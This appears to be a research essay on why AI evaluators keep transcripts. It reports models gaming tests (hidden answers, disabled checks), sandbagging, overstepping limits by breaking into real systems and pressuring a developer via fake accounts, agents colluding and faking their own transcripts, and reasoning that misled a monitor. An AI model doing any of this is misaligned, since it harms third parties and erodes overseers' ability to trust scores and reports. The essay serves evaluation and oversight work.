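*T* is the number of tasks, *n*ᵢ is the number of attempts at task *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the number of those attempts that succeeded. C(*a*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *a*, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of five attempts at task *i* in which all five succeeded.

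Suppose an agent tries three tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 9 and 7 times. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten. The number of these groups that contain only successes is 252 for the first task, 126 for the second and 21 for the third. As fractions, these are 1, 0.5 and about 0.08. Their average is pass^5, which is 53%, even though the agent succeeded in 87% of its attempts.

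Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents almost never passed, especially those on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. They had two AI models read the transcripts alongside the airline policy and the answer key, then checked every task themselves. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the written policy. For example, it required the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had database or grading errors, such as a tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin that changed only the price.

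Removing the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents averaged about 1.6% on the flawed half of the test.

The evidence that the tasks were flawed is in the tasks themselves, where anyone can compare the policy with the answer key. The increase alone does not prove it, because removing the 25 hardest tasks from any test would raise the score, and Kirgis and colleagues had looked for flaws among the tasks that agents failed. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks and flagged 24 of them, including 20 that Kirgis and colleagues also flagged. The exact number of flawed tasks is a matter of judgment, but the 20 that both teams flagged make up 40% of the test.

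A careful reader could have found some of these conflicts in the task files, without any transcripts. Other problems appeared only when the test ran. In one task, the simulated customer canceled a flight instead of asking for a certificate.

The transcripts also showed a difference between models that did not appear in their scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues used an AI judge to find sessions in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, though the ratio is uncertain because there were only 13 tasks.

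### Scores that were too high

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman define cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it, so a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or intending to deceive anyone. The table gives lower bounds on the share of transcripts in which cheating produced a successful result.

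| Test | What agents did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (software vulnerabilities) | Crashed the server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the specified flaw | 4.8% |

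Cheating at the rates found on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified would barely change a score. Other evaluators have found larger effects. CAISI reports in its *Background* to the study that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts many test sets. When Scale AI blocked the site, performance fell by about 15%.

The most extreme case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In the transcripts, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and hid code in its trial submissions to expose a task's secret tests. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40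 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the longest tasks and gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged the model's capability from other test scores supplied by OpenAI and from the long-term trend. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" could not have known how much the result depended on a rule for counting cheating. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

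GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, but other models cheat too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating on its cybersecurity tests by every model it examined. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it believes that undetected cheating has not inflated those results. It acknowledges that its methods may become less effective as models improve.

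Evaluators sometimes give agents the answers by accident. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 9 models on 9 tests, in 21,730 sessions that cost about $40,000. One scaffold, which came with an earlier version of the airline test's software, showed the agent a few worked examples before it began. Through an automated reading of the transcripts, Kapoor and colleagues found that these examples included actual tasks from the test, and they had to exclude the runs, which they had already paid for. This closely parallels confession contamination, because the people who ran the test did not know they were supplying the answers.

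### Scores that were too low

Graders can also mark correct work as wrong. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 17%.

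A model can also score badly because it doesn't try. In AISI's study of 6,390 security-puzzle transcripts, the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the puzzles at least once in ten attempts, but one older model, which AISI anonymized as B4, often refused to try. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in these were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed this refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

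The scaffold seems to have made this worse. AISI allowed unlimited guesses, so a refusal counted as one more wrong answer and the session continued. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve puzzles it had never attempted.

Other models gave up more gradually. They stopped using their tools and declared the puzzle impossible, asked the user for help or summarized their progress. One opened a long resignation message with "My dearest friend". The transcripts also showed that two models from one developer hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high. AISI did not fix these problems and repeat the test, so it doesn't know how many more puzzles the models would have solved without them.

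The AI Security Institute (AISI) also published a short account of the study, which doesn't quite match the full version. The short account describes one agent that refused in 10% of its attempts and another that triggered the developer's policy warnings in 30%. In the full study, both figures appear to belong to the same model, B5. The short account also omits B4's 30% refusal rate, which was the more serious problem. This looks like an ordinary mistake in condensing a long document, but readers can find it only because AISI published both versions.

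Broken tools are another common cause of low scores. Kapoor and colleagues had an AI model analyze 1,634 transcripts from three tests. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some of these agents would have failed anyway, so the obstacles probably caused fewer than 40% of the failures.

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. The score would show the wrong answers but not the reasoning behind them.

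### Harmful steps behind a pass or a fail

Kapoor and colleagues read transcripts for harmful mistakes as well as for cheating, because a web agent that leaks the user's credit card number can get the same score of zero as one that declines to answer. They found that some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, and others refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

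A correct answer can also follow troubling reasoning. In some sessions, o3 considered deliberately underperforming but then answered honestly. The result was the same as if it had never considered underperforming, so the problem was visible only in its written reasoning.

In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to break into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. The run would have counted as an ordinary failure in a pass rate. A security alert drew attention to the attempt, which shows that evaluators also need protections that work during a session.

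A pass can also hide poor-quality work, but finding it may not require a transcript. METR found that project maintainers would reject nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the automatic tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole. Both checks require only the finished work.

### How AI models read transcripts

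Most of these studies used software to select transcripts for people to read. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes "scanners", each of which looks for one kind of behavior and labels it. The simplest scanners search for words. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but found that models also refused in many other ways. They then had an AI model read each full transcript and choose one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

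To check a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts and compare their labels with the scanner's. Researchers usually report precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the scanner finds. Dubois and colleagues checked 400 samples and report a score of 0.998 out of 1 for detecting whether a model had refused, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The researcher who built the scanner also supplied the human labels, which they considered acceptable because refusals are fairly easy to recognize.

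Judging whether a test is faulty is much harder. The table compares other checks of the airline tasks with Kirgis and colleagues' labels.

| Who checked | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The AI models missed very little but raised many false alarms. If Kirgis and colleagues had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. The models were useful for producing a list for people to check. CAISI deliberately uses AI reviewers this way, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It starts with "overzealous" reviewers that flag too much, and people then sort through the results. CAISI also found that reviewers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what not to flag.

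How much a false alarm matters depends on the question. Someone looking for cases where a model deleted a database can check every alarm, so the main danger is missing a case. Someone estimating how often models cheat has to worry about both false alarms and missed cases. Checking only the flagged transcripts measures precision but doesn't reveal missed cases, so Dubois and colleagues recommend also sampling transcripts that the scanner did not flag.

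Dubois and colleagues found that their AI scanner sometimes started working on the puzzle in a transcript instead of grading the transcript. AI readers can also miss details in the middle of a long text, favor answers from models similar to themselves, or report something that isn't there. Asking them for the message number behind each label makes the last error easier to catch.

Asking the tested model what it did is a poor substitute for reading the transcript. In AISI's study of cheating, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they had not mentioned it in their written reasoning either. An evaluator who keeps only the model's closing account therefore has a similar problem to a court that has only an officer's report. The record of tool calls is better evidence because it shows what the model did.

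The cost of scanning is modest for a large evaluator. AISI paid about £30 for each scanner it ran on 90 long transcripts, and £300 in total. At the same rate, running one scanner on all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100. Successful sessions tend to be shorter, so the actual cost would probably be lower. These figures don't include the staff time needed to design the scanner and check its labels.

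### Objections to reading transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues agree in principle that evaluators should write better tests, but doubt that even careful evaluators can foresee every shortcut. METR's experience supports that doubt. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks and updated another 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. Months later, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on the revised set that METR could not get a reliable result.

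Reading transcripts also tends to lead to better tests. After searching its transcripts, CAISI blocked internet access in its coding tests and rewrote its rules for several others. One old rule had banned models from looking up any additional information about a software flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the program's source code. Better tests can remove one reason to search transcripts, though, because an evaluator who has blocked the internet no longer needs to check whether a model found answers online.

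How a model reaches a solution matters because a test is supposed to predict how the model will do elsewhere. An agent that copies repairs from a project's history has nothing to copy when nobody has fixed the bug yet. CAISI adds that accepting shortcuts puts models that follow the spirit of the instructions at a disadvantage. The objection that a solution found by an unexpected shortcut is still a solution may hold for a customer who only wants a bug fixed.

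The most serious objection is that the AI readers can make the same kinds of mistakes as the models they are checking. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one kind of behavior in a text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. That is plausible for refusals, but the 66% precision on the airline tasks shows that it doesn't hold for every question. Pilditch and colleagues warn that an AI judge can make an evaluation harder to understand, since it produces more text, may sound too confident and can be difficult to check.

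The most striking results may also not be typical. Researchers are more likely to publish when reading the transcripts revealed something, so a typical test probably has flaws in fewer than half of its tasks. Several of the studies share authors, and some of Kirgis's co-authors work at Transluce, Meridian Labs and Apollo Research, which develop software for analyzing transcripts. CAISI's search is a useful comparison because it covered the center's own past evaluations and mostly found low rates of successful cheating.

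### What needs permanent storage

Many of these discoveries required only that someone read the transcripts promptly. An evaluator who checked the first few dozen of B4's sessions would have noticed the refusals and could have changed the setup before running the rest. An early check would also have caught missing files, broken tools and the leaked examples in the airline scaffold. Once the evaluator has fixed such a problem and repeated the test, the faulty transcripts are mainly useful to outsiders who want to check the explanation of what went wrong.

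Some corrections don't need transcripts. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The mistake was in the analysis of the scores, so nobody could have found it by reading transcripts. METR needed the scores and the analysis code to correct it.

Permanent storage matters most when someone thinks of a new question after the evaluation is over. CAISI could search its past evaluations for cheating only because it had kept the transcripts. When SWE-bench users discovered that agents could find repairs in a project's history, outsiders went back through the stored transcripts to see how much this had affected the leaderboard. The original evaluators could not have checked for a shortcut they did not know about. If only the scores had been kept, checking would have meant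 running the models again, and a developer may have withdrawn an old model by then.

A label for each of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts would be enough to recalculate the result under any of METR's three counting rules. But someone who disagreed about what counts as cheating would need the transcripts to relabel the attempts. To make such an analysis repeatable, Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping the source transcripts, the list of selected runs, the AI judge's settings, and its answers, which may differ if the judge is run again.

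## Incidents and public claims re-examined through stored transcripts

Stored transcripts can correct accounts of incidents and public claims as well as test scores. In 2026, they revealed break-ins by Anthropic's models that the company had not noticed, and further study of the transcripts led it to withdraw its first explanation. In two earlier episodes, in 2022 and 2023, public stories about a model were based on only part of the record.

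### Two early accounts built on partial records

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published a conversation with the company's chatbot LaMDA under the title "Is LaMDA Sentient? — an Interview". It reads as one continuous exchange in which LaMDA describes its feelings and its fear of being turned off. According to an accompanying note, Lemoine and a collaborator had joined several separate chats and edited some of their own questions for readability, but had not edited LaMDA's answers.

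In one of the edited questions, Lemoine assumes that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA agrees. Lemoine disclosed the editing, and the changes may have been trivial. But readers did not have the original wording, which mattered more than usual because chatbots tend to go along with the premise of a question.

The system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 included a short account of a safety test that became famous. The model messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. Readers could easily conclude that GPT-4 had devised the plan and carried it out alone.

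The evaluators, a team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR, then explained that a researcher had operated the web browser for GPT-4 and had suggested using TaskRabbit. GPT-4 still came up with the lie itself, so the story is still evidence that it could deceive someone, but much weaker evidence that it could plan and act without help.

### Anthropic's search of its stored tests

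On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then searched stored records of its own cybersecurity tests for sessions in which a Claude model had reached the internet when it should not have been able to. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day.

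The search covered 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to three organizations. Four runs affected the same organization, where Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 outside systems ran it. An internal research model carried out the sixth. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, its partner for these tests, had known about it.

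Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions. The earliest of these runs dated from April, so the evidence had been stored for about three months.

This differs from a disputed interrogation, where the suspect knows what happened and can ask for the tape. The two organizations had no reason to ask for anything, so only someone who already held the transcripts could have started the review.

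The website btw.media objected that Anthropic had published the number of runs it searched but not its full search criteria or any analysis of false alarms and missed cases. The objection turned out to be sound, because the search had missed some transcripts.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, explains how the July search missed an incident. The company had used an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a batch that the agent had overlooked, from runs that also had internet access. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

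Preparing the files for an outside reader revealed that the collection was incomplete, without METR having to read anything.

Anthropic then searched far more widely, covering all of its Frontier Red Team's transcripts, as well as training environments, sub-agent logs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

| When | Transcripts searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 23–24 | 141,006 | Three incidents, in six runs |
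| August | The batch that the July search missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| Before September 9 | About 481 million | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

The first stage of the last search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. A person who spent one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years.

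The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful check, but four cases are too few to show that it rarely misses one. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in 16. Its designers also knew what the four looked like, so it may have been worse at finding unfamiliar incidents. The result also concerns severity, so it does not rule out smaller incidents.

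### The explanation Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they assumed the real systems they found were simulated parts of the exercise. The company called this assumption arguably reasonable.

The July account already contained some evidence against that view. It reported that Opus 4.7 had recognized the systems as real and continued anyway, and that Mythos 5 had written, early in its run, that publishing the software on the real internet would be wrong. Mythos 5 then decided that the internet it could see was a simulation, and never went back to the question.

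In September, Anthropic wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on the basis of Claude's own statements. It now attributes the incidents partly to the models' biased reasoning, in which they interpret evidence in ways that justify what they are doing, and their recklessness, in which they keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The misconfiguration is still part of the explanation, because Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

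The tool results in the Mythos 5 transcript were an important part of the new evidence. Anthropic showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of them pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning only three times, for about 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address the question the rest of the time.

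The comparison is slightly uneven, because the copies were asked directly whether the system was real and nobody had asked the original. But the original gave the opposite answer far more often than it gave no answer. If Anthropic had kept only the model's reasoning, or a summary of it, it could not have checked that reasoning against what the model had seen.

In July, Anthropic noted that its most recent model, the internal research model, stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. The company thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, though it warned against drawing conclusions from three cases. The September assessment reports that when Anthropic restarted the model from that point in the stored transcript, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic now says the original decision to stop may have been lucky. The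 July account described the session correctly, but one session is poor evidence of what a model usually does.

The fourth incident only partly fits the July explanation. The early version of Opus 4.6 referred to its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, as expected under that explanation. But it never described its surroundings as simulated or asked whether it had permission to attack these targets. It had first accidentally made its assigned target unreachable, then tried to abandon the task. A fault in Anthropic's testing software prevented this, and the model tried seven more times. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to stop.

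The new explanation is more careful than the old one, but it comes from the same company and has gaps. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its attempts to read the model's internal state only weakly suggested a mismatch with what the model wrote. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify passages and could not check all of their work by hand. It has studied the January incident in less depth than the others, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

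Anthropic also had to correct two details in the September assessment a day after publication. The registry had removed the malicious software in less than an hour, not after about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighboring system, not several. The July account had been closer to the truth on both points. A later, longer summary can be less accurate in some details, which is a reason to keep the transcripts even after a thorough report.

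### When the model's own account misleads the reader

Anthropic also tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor uses an AI model to read transcripts after a session and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and the activity therefore permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

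An inaccurate police report had a similar effect on volunteers who watched footage of an arrest, but here the misleading account was inside the transcript.

Always removing the reasoning would not solve the problem. In the research model's session, the tool calls and results alone did not trigger the monitor, which flagged the session only because the model had written in its reasoning about the harm it was causing. An evaluator therefore has good reason to keep the reasoning as well as the tool calls and results, and to have them read both separately and together.

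The archive also let Anthropic check whether training had encouraged biased reasoning, which it had not been tracking before the incidents. It had AI models search training sessions for milder examples, such as a model deciding that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. Such reasoning appeared in 3.4% of sessions early in Mythos 5's training and 2.0% near the end. This decline is evidence against training having steadily rewarded it, although the mild cases may have little to do with the severe one. The company did not find a single root cause.

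The company did find one decision that it now regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them on tasks designed to teach the model when to stop. Employees found the other version much more usable, and the company released that one. Later training experiments indicated that the tasks reduce biased reasoning, which the company could not have established by reading old transcripts alone.

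### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face attack, which had prompted Anthropic's search. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days between late July and mid-August.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents went on to take part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and that stealing the answers was a less common motive.

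The transcripts were especially valuable because METR could not run the main model again. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. To test a new idea about the model's behavior, METR had to look for evidence in the transcripts.

OpenAI chose the period that METR would cover, June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the agents' internal communication software on June 26, and that the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened on July 13. But agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The scope excluded both, along with the question of how the behavior had arisen in training. Like a recording that starts late, these limits allow a good account of the attack but not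 of what led up to it.

Even within the period, part of the record was missing. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the software the agents had been using to communicate, which erased the messages they had left there. This was part of its response to a security problem, and there is no sign that it meant to destroy evidence. METR saw only one transcript from the days before the replacement and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing from those days. An evaluator could avoid this kind of loss by copying such a system before replacing it.

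METR started with about 80 transcripts from the following week and had about 285 by the end of the first visit. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete the set was, METR took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It could trace only three of the fifteen sampled messages that concerned the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

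For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and provided transcripts of the agents that had interacted with the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR tried to trace another 100 messages. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six, and one remained unexplained. It estimates that the final set includes the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, and a little over 90% of the activity itself.

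The fuller set of transcripts changed the findings. With the 285 selected transcripts, METR had been unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. During the first two visits, it thought that "PHASEONE", a label that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of a group project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out work to many of the others. METR learned only on the last visit that some agents had faked tool results in their own transcripts.

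The test with randomly chosen messages is one of the most useful parts of the investigation because it let METR measure completeness without relying on OpenAI's word. The test required two separate records, the agents' transcripts and the message board, so an evaluator with only one set of files could not run it.

Most of the transcripts that METR received were still missing a little activity. Some ended early. In others, the agent's computer environment had been reset to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. One agent wrote about finding messages that it had sent but did not remember. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct the times and checked them against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

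Three people could not read all the material in six days, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR used about $400,000 worth of credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that METR did not notice for some time, such as overlooking a large amount of data when preparing a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled METR on purpose.

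METR says it is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. It also depended on OpenAI for access, and the company could remove non-public information from the published report. These weaknesses matter most for claims that something was rare or absent. For example, METR found only a few weak signs of agents trying to hide their actions from people, but it could not rule out that its scans had missed clearer ones. The main findings are better supported because many messages and transcripts point to them.

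### What the archives failed to prevent

Storing the transcripts did not stop any of these attacks. Anthropic's January incident is the clearest missed opportunity. All four of the company's incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, and the January model reached the internet by the same route that the research model used later. The January model had also tried eight times to abandon its task. Anyone who read its transcript that month would probably have discovered the open connection before the next incident in April.

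OpenAI also had an early warning in a transcript from June 26, which shows an agent noticing that others were leaving messages for one another. An outage on July 4, caused by the volume of the agents' activity, prompted a security investigation. OpenAI restarted its experiments on July 7, and agents were exchanging messages again by the next day. METR was not asked to examine how OpenAI had handled the problem, so its report does not establish whether anyone had read the June transcript before the restart.

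Expecting their transcripts to be read did not make these agents behave better either. They wrongly believed that the test's scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and many responded by working on ways to falsify the record. This is one unusual group of agents, but it is a reason not to assume that recording deters a model as it may deter a detective.

Other precautions would have done more to prevent the break-ins. Anthropic said in July that checking every route to the internet before the tests began, or monitoring the logs as the tests ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It has since introduced monitors that halt a session if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Reviewing network logs might also have exposed the connection without anyone reading a transcript, but it could not have shown why Opus 4.7 thought it was allowed to attack a real company.

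These cases do not give a reliable incident rate. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven runs out of 481 million, but that total includes a great deal of material from outside cybersecurity testing, and many of those sessions may have had no way to reach a real system. A fairer comparison would use only tests that had an open internet connection and instructions to attack something, and Anthropic has not published that number.

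The cases are also weak evidence of how often keeping an archive is useful. They became public because two companies had stored their transcripts, found something serious in them or had a reason to look, and decided to publish. A developer that deleted its transcripts could have had the same incidents without learning of them, and one that searched a large archive and found nothing would have had much less reason to announce it. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know how many searches found nothing, how many incidents the searches missed, and how many incidents would have been discovered without an archive.

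The two reviews differ in what the transcripts contributed. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, so OpenAI's transcripts mainly helped to explain an attack that Hugging Face had already acted against. Neither of the organizations Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and the break-ins were discovered only because Anthropic searched its stored transcripts.

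## How model transcripts differ from interrogation tapes as evidence

An interrogation happens only once. Jurors can replay the tape, but nobody can rerun the interrogation to find out what the suspect would have said if the detective had never mentioned a knife. An evaluator with a stored transcript can run roughly that test on a model by editing the transcript and rerunning the model from that point. This makes a transcript more useful than a tape in some ways, but other differences make it harder to trust.

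### Restarting a model from a stored transcript

Anthropic relied heavily on resampling in its September 2026 assessment of its models' break-ins. Resampling means restarting a model from a chosen point in a stored transcript, often with the evidence changed, to see what it does. The steps are:

1. Choose a point in the transcript, such as the moment before a harmful action.
2. Give the model everything it had in front of it at that point, either unchanged or with one edit.
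3. Let it continue for one or more turns. In longer continuations, a second model makes up the results of tool calls.
4. Have an AI grader decide whether the model took the action in question.
5. Repeat this many times with and without the edit, and compare the rates.

The two versions differ only in the edit, so a clear difference in their rates shows the edit's effect. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The table shows the results when Anthropic restarted the model with different evidence.

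| Change to the transcript | How often Opus 4.7 acted against the company's systems |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

These figures include cases in which the model only read pages. With the banner in place, the model tried to change data, scan the system or get around a login only about 2% of the time. Evidence that the attack was unauthorized made a large difference, but evidence that the company was real made almost none. A reader of the original transcript could see that the model had not considered permission, but could not tell that a plain prohibition would have stopped it.

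Resampling can also test the evaluator's influence on the outcome. Anthropic's internal research model began looking for other targets after its assigned one shut down. Anthropic restarted it with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time, within four turns of finding that the target was gone.

These experiments do not reproduce the original session exactly. The edits and made-up tool results may look unnatural, and a restarted model starts from a transcript full of its own earlier misconduct, which may encourage it to continue. Anthropic found signs of this effect in Claude Mythos 5. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the transcript, but only 40% when three more turns of the model's own activity followed it.

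Resampling strengthens the case for complete records, because researchers can only restart what someone has kept. They need:

- the exact version of the model that the evaluator tested;
- the text the model had in front of it at each step, including its full reasoning and any shortened versions of its history;
- the sampling settings, instructions and tool descriptions;
- the files and software in the environment, or enough recorded tool results for a second model to imitate them.

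The shortened histories matter because they can change a model's answers. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in almost none of its answers just before the software condensed its history for the second time, but in about 40% of them just afterwards. If researchers restarted the model from that later point with its full history, they would be testing a situation the model had never been in.

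Outside evaluators rarely have everything on the list. Providers usually withhold the full reasoning and eventually withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

Being able to rerun a model weakens the case for keeping some records. An evaluator that loses the transcripts of a short exam-style test can usually replace them easily while the model is still available. Rerunning doesn't work for Anthropic's incidents, in which each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and depended on a configuration mistake. It also works badly for rare behavior. If a model does something in one session out of 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 new sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing it again.

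### One session out of many possible ones

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same model can behave differently under identical instructions. An evaluator usually wants to know how a model tends to behave, and even a complete transcript can't show this, because it records only one of many sessions that could have happened. A court, by contrast, usually wants to know what happened in one particular interrogation, which a complete recording can show.

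Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

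Someone who read one of these 43 transcripts at random would have had a 79% chance of seeing none of this behavior, and someone who read five would have had a 29% chance. Someone who read only one of the nine bad transcripts could easily have thought that the model always behaved this way. Even with all 43 transcripts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35% (a 95% interval that treats the runs as independent).

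An evaluator that publishes one transcript should explain how it chose that one. Opus 4.7 had four runs, and Anthropic studied the one with the most aggressive actions most closely. That is a sensible way to investigate an incident, but the run is not typical of the model.

Restarted copies of Anthropic's research model backed off only 5.5% of the time, but Anthropic followed each copy for at most ten actions, so some might have stopped later. If each further stretch of ten actions gave a copy another 5.5% chance of stopping, about half of the copies would stop within 120 actions. But a copy that ignores one warning may also be likely to ignore the next, and could then continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which possibility is closer to the truth.

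Random variation is a reason to keep transcripts of every attempt, including the uneventful ones, rather than one complete transcript as an example. Without the 34 other runs, nobody could work out how often AISI's test went wrong.

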